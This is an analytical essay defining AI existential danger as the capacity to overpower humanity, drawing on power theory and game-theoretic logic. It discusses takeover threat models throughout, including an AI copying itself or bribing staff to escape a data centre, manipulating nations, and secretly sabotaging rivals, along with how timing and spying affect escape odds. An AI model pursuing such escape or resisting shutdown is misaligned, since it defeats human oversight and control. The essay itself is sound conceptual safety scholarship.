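# Existential danger from AI defined as the ability to overpower humanity

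## The definition and the ideas behind it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and about which AI systems would pose the danger. Under one definition, the overpowering definition, an AI is an existential danger if it can impose its will on humanity in a way humanity can neither stop nor undo. Several writers have arrived at similar definitions, some through technical AI research and some through public advocacy.

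The definition sets four conditions, and a system must meet all of them. First, the AI can impose its will, meaning it can bring about the outcome it is pursuing whether or not people consent. "Will" need not imply consciousness; a chess program pursues checkmate in the relevant sense. Second, it can do this to humanity as a whole, so a system that could subdue only one company or one country does not qualify. Third, it can succeed even if people resist with whatever they have. Fourth, the result is permanent, so no later generation can reverse it. Because the definition concerns what an AI can do, it may apply to one that has never harmed anyone.

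Discussions of this danger also use the terms "AI takeover" and "loss of control". An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems seize power over the world from humans. Loss of control is a condition in which an AI operates outside effective human direction, though writers disagree about how severe and lasting it must be. An AI that meets the overpowering definition could carry out a takeover, whether or not it has begun one.

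### Existential risk as lost potential

The word "existential" comes from a literature that covers nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroids as well as AI. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), sorts dangers by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would suffer). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal, which is Bostrom's word for harm that kills its targets or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade counts as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though Bostrom adds that this does not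 make such disasters acceptable.

Bostrom restated the idea in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) as a threat of the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He divided such risks into four classes, only one of which is extinction. In the second, humanity survives but stagnates, never reaching the level of technology open to it. In the third, it reaches that level in a way that is irremediably flawed. In the fourth, it reaches that level with good prospects but later ruins them.

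In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Besides extinction, he includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. New dark ages would be terrible but would not qualify. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) compares Ord's wording with Bostrom's from 2013 and judges the two essentially equivalent.

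Both definitions concern what humanity would lose, and neither mentions power. An asteroid that killed everyone would cause an existential catastrophe, even though it has no will to impose. Bostrom's 2002 paper does mention power, but only as an assumption, whereas the overpowering definition makes it the criterion. In a short passage on badly programmed superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field), Bostrom imagined engineers mistakenly giving the first such system goals that lead it to wipe out the human race, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so".

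Greaves's discussion of existential catastrophe helps make part of the case for this switch. On the readings she finds plausible, "potential" is at least partly about value, so we can't say how much of it an event destroys without saying which futures would have been good. A writer can replace or supplement such language with a description of the cases they think matter most. Greaves observes that this often narrows a definition and can help focus attention, and that people with different values or factual beliefs may see a wider gap between the two versions. She was not discussing the overpowering definition, and she doubts that existential catastrophe itself needs a purely descriptive definition. Her account still applies, because whether an AI could hold out against all human opposition is a question of fact, and two people can agree on the answer while disagreeing completely about what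 makes a future good. However, humanity could lose power without the future losing value, or the reverse.

The two approaches also use the word "humanity" differently. *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, a post by the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that Ord singles out human beings because they are the only creatures known to respond to moral reasons, and that he extends the term to any new moral agents people create. An AI might therefore belong to "humanity" in Ord's sense. The overpowering definition needs the narrower meaning, limited to human beings, because the AI has to be separate from the humanity it could overpower.

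### Turing and Wiener

People worried about machines taking power before they described existential risk in terms of humanity's potential. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, raised the worry in a 1951 lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*. He supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and thought they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, crediting the thought to Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. His argument rests entirely on a difference in ability and does not assume malice. Turing did not say what control would consist of, or whether people could ever take it back.

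Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine they made. He argued that machines already worked much faster than people on a limited range of tasks, even where they were no more intelligent, so people might not understand what a machine had done until long after it had finished. Their criticism would then come too late to matter, much as a driver may hit a wall before reacting to the sight of it.

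Wiener had some modest evidence from checkers programs that learned from past games. After 10 to 20 hours of training, they could beat the person who had programmed them, although they stayed clumsy in the endgame. Wiener took this to show that they had escaped their maker's fully effective control. That conclusion seems too quick, because the programmer who lost at checkers could still turn off the computer.

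Wiener's argument about information is better. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because the body fails to register its own position. Similarly, if a machine works too fast for people to follow, they may not know when to use its off switch until it is too late. Human resistance can therefore fail even if the machine does nothing to oppose it.

Wiener warned, in a passage that later writers on AI risk still quote, that if people use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. His warning covers both whether anyone can interfere with the machine and whether its purpose is right. The overpowering definition includes only the question of interference. Under this definition, an AI that nobody could stop or reverse would be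 an existential danger even if its purpose seemed good.

The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Vernor Vinge wrote in a 1993 essay that humans could go extinct if nobody could prevent or confine the singularity, his term for a runaway advance in machine intelligence.

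### Why define the danger by an ability

More recent definitions include the published one closest to the overpowering definition, by the AI researchers Critch and Krueger. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they coined the term "prepotent" for AI whose effects on the world would be at least as great as humanity's and which no group of humans could stop or reverse.

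*Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk*, an introductory essay for scientists and politicians, describes the conflict between an AI and people as a game. The AI has a target state of the world and a plan for reaching it. People who dislike the target try to correct the AI's decisions, block its actions or turn it off. The AI wins if it reaches its target anyway. The essay calls this a "game of dominance", in which the winner can force decisions on the loser. It calls an AI "uncontrollable" if the AI can get around or counter nearly all such human measures. This standard is a little weaker than the overpowering definition, because an AI that one last measure could still defeat might count as uncontrollable but could not overpower humanity.

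The verb "overpower" appears in campaign material. *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, a page from the advocacy group ControlAI, reports warnings from AI experts that superintelligent AIs "could overpower and wipe out humanity". That phrase combines overpowering people with killing them, but the definition requires only the ability to overpower them.

These versions all describe something a system could do. This is useful in practice because people can ask about an ability while the system is still in the laboratory, though whether they can answer is a harder question. A definition in terms of damage could classify an AI only after the damage, when nobody could use the classification. Existential risks allow no second chances, as Ord stresses, so they call for foresight where people would usually learn by trial and error. Wiener's point about speed is another reason to ask early, since criticism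 that comes after a fast machine has finished is worthless.

A definition by ability also does without the notion of superintelligence. Critch and Krueger avoid that notion on purpose, on the grounds that an AI could pose a significant existential risk without every competence the word implies. Their comparison is with a virus. A virus can destroy a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense; it has only to overwhelm or evade the immune system, which is one specific problem. They suggest three capacities, any of which might be enough to put an AI beyond human power to stop:

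- doing science and engineering better than the world's top human experts combined
- copying itself and consuming physical resources too fast for civilisation to intervene
- manipulating whole nations into giving up control of their resources

If an AI could defeat every human attempt to stop it despite obvious gaps in its abilities, those gaps would not protect humanity, and a definition that required general superiority would miss the danger. The distinction may matter less in practice, though. An AI that outdoes all the world's leading scientists and engineers combined is superintelligent, or close to it, by most people's standards. The other two capacities are narrower, but human societies adapt, and defeating all of them permanently might still require broad competence.

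Existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe. To estimate it, one needs to know whether an AI is able to overpower humanity, how likely it is to use that ability, and what would happen if it did. Existential danger, defined as an ability, covers only the first of these.

### A hiring tool and a power grid

Suppose a company screens job applications with an AI tool that marks down qualified women because it learned from the decisions of biased recruiters. The harm is serious, and many of the applicants may never find out. But the company can switch the tool off, a court can award compensation, and a legislature can ban the practice. If every large employer on Earth used the same tool, the harm would be global, but these remedies would still be available. Critch and Krueger judged the AI of 2020 too limited in capability and scope to pose an existential risk. They thought problems such as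 fairness and accountability could still become matters of existential safety once AI systems had far more influence over the world.

Now suppose an AI runs the world's electricity grids, communication networks, ports and payment systems, and could keep control of them against all opposition. It could lock out engineers who tried to shut it down and stop governments from building replacements. Armies that attacked it would be attacking the systems that feed their own populations, and they would fail even if they accepted that harm. Later generations could do no better. So far, this AI may have kept the systems running and hurt no one, while the hiring tool has denied thousands of women a job. Under the overpowering definition, the AI is still an existential danger and the hiring tool is not.

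## What it means to overpower someone

The AI that runs the world's electricity grids has power over people, but so does the company with the biased hiring tool, because a rejected applicant can't get the job by objecting. Having power over people therefore doesn't explain why only the AI could overpower humanity. Sociologists and political scientists have argued for a century about what it means for one party to have power over another. They had governments, employers and ruling classes in mind, so their definitions may not work when one party is a machine and the other is a whole species.

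### Weber and Dahl

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". He left open what that probability rests on, because almost any quality a person has might, in the right circumstances, let him impose his will. This definition suits AI well because nobody can list in advance the means an AI might use. It applies whether the AI gets its way through weapons, money or talk.

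Weber distinguished power from *Herrschaft* (which his translators call "imperative control"), the probability that a particular group will obey a particular command. Unlike power, imperative control requires at least some voluntary submission, even if people obey only out of habit or calculation. In Weber's example of power, a big bank may be able to force other banks into a cartel without any authority to give them orders. An AI could go further than the bank and get its way without anyone's cooperation, just as a government can flood a valley to make a reservoir without the villagers' obedience if they are unable to stop the water.

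Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes another translation of Weber's definition, which has "a man or a number of men", so by analogy several AIs acting together could hold power jointly. The definition is harder to apply to a whole species. States, companies and individuals resist, usually while other people side with whatever they are resisting, but humanity has never resisted anything as a single body. "Humanity's resistance" therefore has to mean whatever people could do, separately or together, if they set out to stop the AI. Power in Weber's sense also comes in degrees and can be lost. A dictator with an even chance of surviving next year's revolt has a good deal of power, but an AI in his position would not meet the definition of overpowering humanity, because people might still get rid of it.

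The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), began from what people do rather than from whose will prevails. For him, A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". A man who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even if they all keep to the right. A policeman who makes them turn when they would have driven straight on does have it. Dahl made this comparison into a measure. If w is something A might do and x is a response B might make, the amount of A's power is

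M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the threat made no difference, Dahl's power would be zero. This measure can also be negative, as when a father's request that his son mow the lawn reliably makes the son go swimming instead.

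Dahl restricted power to relations among human beings, mainly to keep his task manageable, but the arithmetic also works if A is an AI. He allowed B to be a group, a government or a nation-state, so letting B be all of humanity stretches his definition, but not absurdly. He also required some connection between A and B, so an AI on a sealed computer whose output nobody reads has no power over anyone, however clever it is.

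M measures B's conduct, so it can't capture the power of an AI that suddenly killed everyone, because that AI would not have got anybody to do anything. M also doesn't measure resistance, since Jones may have been quite happy to read the book once somebody pushed him.

Dahl also admitted that he had no satisfying way to combine the number of people affected, the range of things they do and the change in probability into a single scale. For example, he could get ten students to turn up for a Friday exam, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought it would be arbitrary to say which of them had more power unless the two relationships were somehow comparable. It would be at least as arbitrary to add up an AI's power and humanity's and see which total is larger. The overpowering definition doesn't require these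 totals, because it depends only on who gets their way when the two sides want incompatible things.

### Lukes, and whether shaping people's wishes counts

The political theorist Steven Lukes thought that looking for open clashes misses some of the most effective uses of power. In an encyclopedia entry, Lukes (2012) describes how the idea developed. Dahl's study of New Haven looked for an elite that regularly won open disagreements, and found that different groups won on different issues. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also keep a grievance off the agenda, for instance through censorship or by manipulating procedures, so that no open disagreement occurs. Lukes added that the powerful may shape what others believe and want, in which case there may be no grievance to suppress. In his book *Power: A Radical View*, quoted in *Lukes on power* (2010), he calls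 preventing conflict from arising the "most effective and insidious use of power".

Critics often say that Dahl's concept of power was too narrow to cover this, but Baldwin argues that the whole debate had little or nothing to do with the abstract concept in Dahl's 1957 article. Dahl's formula supports Baldwin at least on this point, because it compares two probabilities and allows any reason for the difference between them. A professor who made Jones want to read the book would have as much power over his holiday reading as one who threatened him.

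Suppose an AI gets people to want whatever it is pursuing, so nobody resists and it never has to defeat anyone. Whether it could overpower them depends on what would happen if they found out and objected. For example, a recommendation system might change what its users want by making them angrier, because anger keeps them watching. Once they notice, they can delete it and a regulator can ban it, and the system has no way to prevent either. Its influence may do a lot of damage, but it does not have the ability to overpower them.

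Suppose an AI can persuade anyone it reaches, including the engineers and ministers who set out to switch it off. Refusing to listen doesn't help, because the AI can always reach people through someone they trust. Precautions against persuasion are part of people's resistance, and here they fail. This AI could overpower humanity if everything else people tried would also fail and the result were permanent. Critch and Krueger's example of an AI that manipulates whole nations into giving up their resources fits this case, provided the nations could not see what was happening and stop it.

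The test is about what would happen if people objected, and one reason to prefer it to Lukes's own definition is that it doesn't depend on what their interests are. For Lukes, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. Applying this to an AI would require saying what humanity's real interests are, which brings back the disagreement about good futures that a definition in terms of ability was meant to avoid. Lukes's account is also broader, because A need not intend the effect. Dowding (2006), in *Three‐Dimensional Power*, separates people who dominate knowingly from people who do so without realising it. The overpowering definition, by contrast, covers only an AI that is pursuing some outcome.

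The test is hard to apply. Lukes asks how anyone could tell, when there is no visible conflict, whether power has produced people's consent. One answer he discusses comes from James Scott, who studied slaves, serfs and prisoners and concluded that their apparent contentment was a performance, because in private they kept voicing dissent and devising ways to thwart their masters. Another comes from Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences, in which people adjust their desires to what seems feasible. If a population seems content with its AI, observers can't tell from that alone whether many people would still resist, as Scott's account suggests, or whether they have given up on wanting anything else, as Elster's suggests.

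### Three ways to be disempowered

Lukes points out that someone can have power without exercising it, and so could an AI. Most writing on AI takeover tries to show that AI systems might acquire vast power. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) assumes this, and also that the systems would not care about human flourishing, and asks what people would lose as a result.

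Bales distinguishes two senses of power. Power-over is roughly Dahl's notion, the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Power-to is the ability to do a broad range of things, whether or not that involves controlling anyone. A person can be subject to power-over without losing anything that matters. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and to help them. Only illegitimate power-over, which Bales calls domination, disempowers people.

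Losing power-to is a different kind of harm. The form of power-to that most concerns Bales is the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes finding food and shelter and forming relationships. He calls it incapacitation when an AI undermines this capacity. His third category is disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales would not count humanity as fully disenfranchised if a human dictator still chose where civilisation went, because a human would still be playing the central role.

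These can occur separately. If AI systems ran the world and kept everyone housed, fed and entertained, people might be entirely disenfranchised but barely incapacitated. Disenfranchisement comes closest to what the overpowering definition describes, since it is the only one of the three that concerns humanity as a species rather than individual people. But overpowering someone means being able to win a contest if there is one, and humanity might become disenfranchised without any contest, as in gradual disempowerment, where AI replaces people in one role after another.

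### Why an AI's gain need not be humanity's loss

Bales shows that the prediction that AI systems will gain power does not imply that humans will probably lose it, because that inference equivocates between two kinds of power. Domination requires someone to dominate, so one party gains that kind of power only when another loses it. But the prediction about AI systems concerns power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. The prediction rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that money, technology and similar resources are useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire them. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and be able to do far more than before, and so can the patients who recover.

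Repairing the argument requires showing how an AI's power-to would cause people to lose something. Bales offers two ways to do this.

In the first, AI systems acquire power over people because it helps them achieve their goals. Human labour might be useful to them, and controlling people would reduce the risk that people shut them down or build competitors. Whether this counts as domination depends partly on how the systems acquire power and on what makes power illegitimate. If an AI gets human labour by paying good wages, people may be no worse off, and on one view that would not be domination. Bales thinks it would be, because the AI would be acting for its own ends and would benefit workers only incidentally.

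How much damage an AI does depends on how broad its goal is. Bales contrasts a trading system that aims to give advice on one trade within the next minute with one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no time limit. The first has little reason to run people's lives, but the second might try to get as much work as possible out of them and might suppress even minor human interference as a threat. It would also have more reason to redirect civilisation's resources towards its goal. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such broad goals.

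The second repair doesn't require the AI to control anyone. Acquiring resources sometimes deprives others of them. Theft does this, and so does buying up a scarce supply, though a new mining technique may increase the supply for everybody. An AI with a goal it could never finish might take so much that people couldn't live well, or at all. Bales cites an extreme version of this worry from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that an AI indifferent to people might still take them apart to use their atoms for something else. Bales adds that nobody has established that AI systems will have such extreme goals. Still, the example matters for defining overpowering, because an AI that wanted people only for their atoms wouldn't need them to obey it.

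### When an AI would bother

Bales attaches two caveats to the first repair, in which AI systems take control of people. First, the AI has to be strong enough to control people, yet weak enough to benefit from their labour or be threatened by their opposition. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone. AI capabilities might pass through it as they improve, or it might not exist, because any system able to control humanity might already be too capable to need people or be threatened by them. Second, even if the zone exists, the disempowerment might be temporary, since a system that outgrew its need to control people might leave them alone.

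His other caveat is that force has to be a better option for the AI than trade. Countries often buy each other's products instead of seizing them, because war is expensive even for the winner. People would retaliate against an AI that attacked them, including with whatever AI systems they still controlled. If several powerful AIs were competing, people might ally with some of them against the others. Trade wouldn't remove the worry completely, because critics have accused countries and institutions of using economic ties to gain power over others, and an AI might do the same. But someone who thinks AI would disempower humanity this way has more to explain.

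These caveats matter less for the overpowering definition than for Bales's own question, because he asks what AI systems would do and the definition is about what they could do. An AI so capable that it has no reason to control people could still overpower them, so it remains an existential danger under the definition even if it never acts. The second caveat is partly about ability, though. The harm an AI could suffer in a war is a reason for it not to fight, but human retaliation and alliances with other AIs are also reasons to think it might lose, in which case it isn't able to overpower humanity.

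Bales concluded in 2024 that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment. He finds the case for human disempowerment relatively strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right that AI systems will be far more capable than humans, have broad goals and pursue power without limit. Without those assumptions he finds it notably weaker, and he considers the existing arguments for them speculative and the matter unsettled. The overpowering definition already requires some of this strength, since it covers only an AI that could defeat everything humanity might try. Calling such an AI an existential danger is therefore not a prediction that anyone will build one.

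One of Bales's scenarios is hard to classify under the definition. People would keep control of most of the Earth's resources, while AI systems took the rest of the Milky Way and built a civilisation there. The AIs might leave the Earth alone because people have weapons destructive enough to deter an attack. Humanity would have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy, so Bales counts it as largely disenfranchised, though he leaves open whether to call this disempowerment. The AIs would have settled the fate of the galaxy regardless of any human objection, but they couldn't take the Earth without suffering unacceptable damage. Whether they would have imposed their will on humanity depends on whether "on humanity" covers everything people might have wanted to influence or only their own lives and planet.

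### Definitions written for AI

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, uses "defeat" literally to mean that "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He explicitly excludes an AI that subtly manipulates people or leaves them less informed. Like the overpowering definition, his claim is about what AI could do, and he leaves the question of why it would attack for later essays.

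Karnofsky argues that AI wouldn't need superintelligence to defeat humanity. Suppose someone develops an AI that can do roughly any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Training it would take far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That estimate assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036 and relies on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra. The copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to run more. They might also recruit human allies through promises, threats or deception, and acquire property where they could operate safely. Karnofsky doesn't count being manipulated as defeat, but manipulation could help AIs bring it about.

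The argument depends heavily on the AIs coordinating. Karnofsky stipulates that they work together against humans, and he dismisses the idea of a balance of power between different companies' AIs because he expects the AIs to be on the same side. If they aren't, Bales's point about alliances applies, and a few hundred million copies that disagree with one another, some of them working for people, would be a much weaker opponent.

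The "game of dominance" in *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk* includes milder contests than Karnofsky's, because the AI can win without anyone dying or losing their freedom. The essay says companies play a version of this game when they lobby against environmental rules or move production to countries with weaker ones. What a win means depends heavily on who the opponents are and how long they keep trying. A company that defeats one regulation has beaten one government once, and that government can pass a stricter law the next year.

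Bostrom's 2014 term "decisive strategic advantage" is more demanding. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, quotes his definition of it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for an AI to achieve "complete world domination". What is sufficient depends on the opposition. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The page adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because a dominant power might also have to be safe from future attacks.

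An AI could overpower humanity without having a decisive strategic advantage. If it deliberately killed everyone and destroyed itself in the process, it would have imposed an outcome that humanity could neither stop nor undo, but it arguably never had a decisive strategic advantage, because it would not have dominated the world. Similarly, if two AIs could each overpower humanity but not defeat each other, neither could dominate the world completely. Both would still meet the overpowering definition, unless people could get one of them to help against the other.

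Sotala introduced a weaker notion, "major strategic advantage", which requires only enough advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defines such a risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths. He set this lower threshold partly because an AI might attack before it was sure of winning. If several AIs each expected that another would soon act first, one might attack early despite a slim chance of success, because its chances would only get worse. It could kill millions of people before humans contained it.

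Humanity might recover from such an attack, in which case the AI would have had a major strategic advantage but not the ability to overpower anyone permanently. A takeover might also involve no deaths. In one of Sotala's scenarios, an AI that never escapes and is officially only an adviser gives Google strategic recommendations. Google follows them and becomes too powerful for society to stop, while code written by the AI quietly sabotages competing projects.

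| Term | What the AI must be able to do | Opposition it must withstand | Must the result be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disenfranchisement (Bales) | Leave humans without influence over how civilisation develops | None, if people don't resist | No |
| Uncontrollable AI | Reach its target state of the world | Nearly all human measures to correct or restrict it | Not stated |
| Defeat (Karnofsky) | Kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone | The combined forces of the whole world | Not stated, though death is permanent |
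| Decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom) | Dominate the world completely | All rivals, including other AIs | Not stated, though it may require safety from future attacks |
| Major strategic advantage (Sotala) | Pose a risk of serious global damage and ten million or more deaths | Enough to do the damage, even if people later stop it | No |
| Overpowering definition | Impose the outcome it is pursuing on humanity | Everything humanity could do | Yes |

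### The sense of power the definition needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* groups Weber with Dahl as a theorist of power-over. The grouping makes sense for power between people, because someone who wants to get their way usually has to make others do something or stop doing something. An AI might not need anyone's obedience, because it could take the resources people live on or kill them. If overpowering meant power-over in Dahl's sense, the definition could exclude the AI that needs people least, even though that AI might be the most dangerous.

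Power-to is too broad, as the example of the cancer researcher shows. An AI could vastly increase what it and people are able to do, and still stop whenever someone told it to. The definition needs a narrower kind of power-to, the ability to determine what happens to humanity even if people do everything they can to prevent it. Weber's phrase "despite resistance" captures this, as long as the will being carried out can concern the state of the world as well as other people's conduct. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* describes a related view, that power is essentially the ability to restrict outcomes. An AI that could rule out every future in which people get their way would have power in this sense, whether it did so by commanding them, persuading them or ignoring them.

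## Stating it mathematically: who can force which outcome

Game theory can describe exactly what it means to get one's way despite resistance. The AI and humanity are treated as two players, and each chooses a plan that specifies what to do in every situation that might arise. An AI plan a and a human plan h together lead to an outcome, o(a, h). Let X be the set of outcomes in which the AI gets what it is pursuing. Treating humanity as one player assumes coordination that people may not manage, but the overpowering definition is about everything they could do.

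The AI can force X if:

there is an AI plan a such that, for every human plan h, o(a, h) is in X.

A weaker statement is that humanity cannot guarantee to prevent X:

for every human plan h, there is an AI plan a such that o(a, h) is in X.

The two statements differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every". If a building has a master key that opens every door, then every door has a key that fits it, but every door can have a key without there being a master key. Similarly, if the AI can force X, then humanity can't guarantee that it will prevent X, but humanity may be unable to guarantee this even when the AI can't force X.

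The order matters because of what each side knows. To force X, the AI needs a single plan that works even if people discover it in advance and choose the best defence against it. Under the weaker statement, some AI plan beats each defence, but the plan can differ from one defence to the next, which is little use to an AI that can't tell which defence it faces.

Game theorists call the first condition alpha-effectivity and the second beta-effectivity. In *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, Aumann (1961) defined both for groups of players, using ideas he had developed with Bezalel Peleg, and showed that they differ. He wanted to know what payoffs a group could secure for its members. In *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, Moulin and Peleg (1982) studied committees and used an effectivity function to record which groups of voters can force the result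 into which sets of outcomes. For example, in a five-member committee that decides by majority vote, any three members can force any option on the ballot, but two members can't force any of them.

*Beyond Ability* (2026) lists some conditions that effectivity functions of this kind satisfy. Nobody can force the impossible, everybody can force the set of all outcomes because some outcome must occur, and anyone who can force a set of outcomes can also force any larger set that contains it. These simple conditions show that the formula is only as demanding as the choice of X. For example, a pocket calculator could force X if X were "the world changes in some way".

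The formula also counts inevitable outcomes as ones the AI can force. If an asteroid is about to kill everyone and neither people nor the AI can deflect it, the formula implies that the AI can force human extinction, because extinction follows whatever the AI does. The definition must therefore also require that X is avoidable, meaning that some AI plan and some human plan together lead to an outcome outside X. Dahl's measure of power deals with the same problem by subtracting the probability that B would have done x anyway.

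### Adding "from now on"

An AI might gain control and later lose it, so the definition also needs a way to express permanence. Computer scientists have a suitable language, developed to describe systems that must work properly whatever their surroundings do. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) describes a game in which every player makes a move at each step, and the moves together determine the next state of the world. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the players in group A have strategies that make ψ true whatever everyone else does. The logic also has operators for time. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) glosses G as "always from now on" and F as "now or sometime in the future".

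In one of Alur and colleagues' examples, a controller operates the gate at a railroad crossing. When the train is outside the gate without permission to enter, the formula ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ G outside is true, which means the controller can keep the train out forever, whatever the train does. But the controller can't force the train to enter, because the train can always stay where it is.

Let L stand for "people have lost control of their future". The ability to make this loss permanent could take two forms:

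⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ F ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ G L

⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ F ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ G L

In the first formula, the AI can eventually reach a state from which it can keep L true forever. In the second, the empty brackets mean that nobody's cooperation is needed, so L stays true whatever anyone does, including the AI. If the AI has to keep guarding human prisoners, the outcome fits the first formula but not the second, since the AI could let them go. Extinction fits both, assuming that nobody can bring people back. Both outcomes are permanent enough for the overpowering definition, which requires only that humanity be unable to undo the result. The point of no return is the moment the world enters such a state. Working out which states qualify is a separate computation.

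Alur and colleagues also distinguish what one side can enforce from what the other side cannot avoid, which is the alpha and beta distinction again. They show that the two are the same when players take turns, as in chess, because whoever moves can see what has happened so far. The two can differ when players move simultaneously, as Alur and colleagues show with a game in which each of two players has only two moves.

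### Two plans and two defences

Their small game has the same structure as this case. An AI in a data centre has two plans for taking permanent control of the world. In plan A, it copies itself over the internet to computers in other countries. In plan B, it bribes the staff to carry its hardware somewhere safe. People can cut the data centre's network connection, which stops only plan A, or replace the staff with guards who can't be bribed, which stops only plan B. They have time to do only one of these.

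| | Defence 1: cut the network | Defence 2: replace the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: copy itself over the internet | AI fails | AI succeeds |
| Plan B: bribe the staff | AI succeeds | AI fails |

No plan works against both defences, so the AI can't force success and the strong statement is false. But neither defence works against both plans, so humanity can't guarantee that the AI will fail, which makes the weak statement true.

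If the two sides choose at the same moment, each should choose at random, because a predictable choice is easy to beat. Suppose the AI picks plan A with probability q. Its chance of success is 1 − q against defence 1 and q against defence 2. The smaller of these is largest when q is one half, so the AI can guarantee itself a 50% chance by tossing a coin. If humanity picks defence 1 with probability r, plan A succeeds with probability 1 − r and plan B with probability r. Humanity can therefore also toss a coin and hold the AI's chance to 50%, so neither side can guarantee itself anything better. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the chance one side can guarantee itself always equals the limit the other can hold it to in a two-player contest where one side wins exactly when the other loses, provided that each has finitely many plans and can randomise.

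If the AI sees which defence people have chosen before it acts, it can always win by answering defence 1 with plan B and defence 2 with plan A. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) explains how to model this kind of sequence by treating the second player's plans as functions that assign a reply to each move the first player might make. Here the AI has four such functions: always A, always B, the pairing that always wins, and the opposite pairing, which always loses. The AI can force success because the winning pairing works whatever humanity does. If people see the AI's plan before choosing a defence, they can always defeat it.

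Its chance of taking over the world is therefore 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on who sees what, even though the plans and defences are the same in all three cases. In a more abstract example from Alur and colleagues, one player sets a variable x and the other sets y. The second player can keep y equal to x at every step only if it sees the new value of x before choosing. Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026) extended the logic so that a formula can specify the order in which players choose, and worked out which outcomes a group can enforce when its members and opponents move in sequence.

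This gives a precise version of Wiener's worry about speed. If a machine can wait until people have committed to a defence and then switch plans before they can react, it is effectively moving second. Faster hardware or better spying could then give an AI the ability to overpower humanity without giving it any new plans. People therefore have a reason to keep their defences secret and to find out what the AI intends.

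Finally, suppose people can cut the electricity to the data centre and that this stops both plans. The AI's chance then falls to zero, even if it knows about the defence in advance. People need only one defence that works, however many others would fail, as long as they know which one it is and can use it in time.

### Overpowering at level p

An AI with a 50% chance of taking permanent control of the world is obviously alarming. But it can't force success, so a strict reading of the definition puts it in the same category as an AI with no chance at all. A graded definition avoids this. An AI can overpower humanity at level p if it has a plan, possibly a randomised one, that succeeds with probability at least p whatever humanity does. The highest level it can reach is:

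v = the maximum over AI plans a of (the minimum over human plans h of P(X happens, given a and h))

In the data centre, v is 0.5 when the two sides choose simultaneously, 1 when the AI sees the defence first, and 0 when people can cut the power. If cutting the power worked only nine times out of ten against either plan, v would be 0.1. Weber already defined power as a probability, so a graded version is consistent with his definition.

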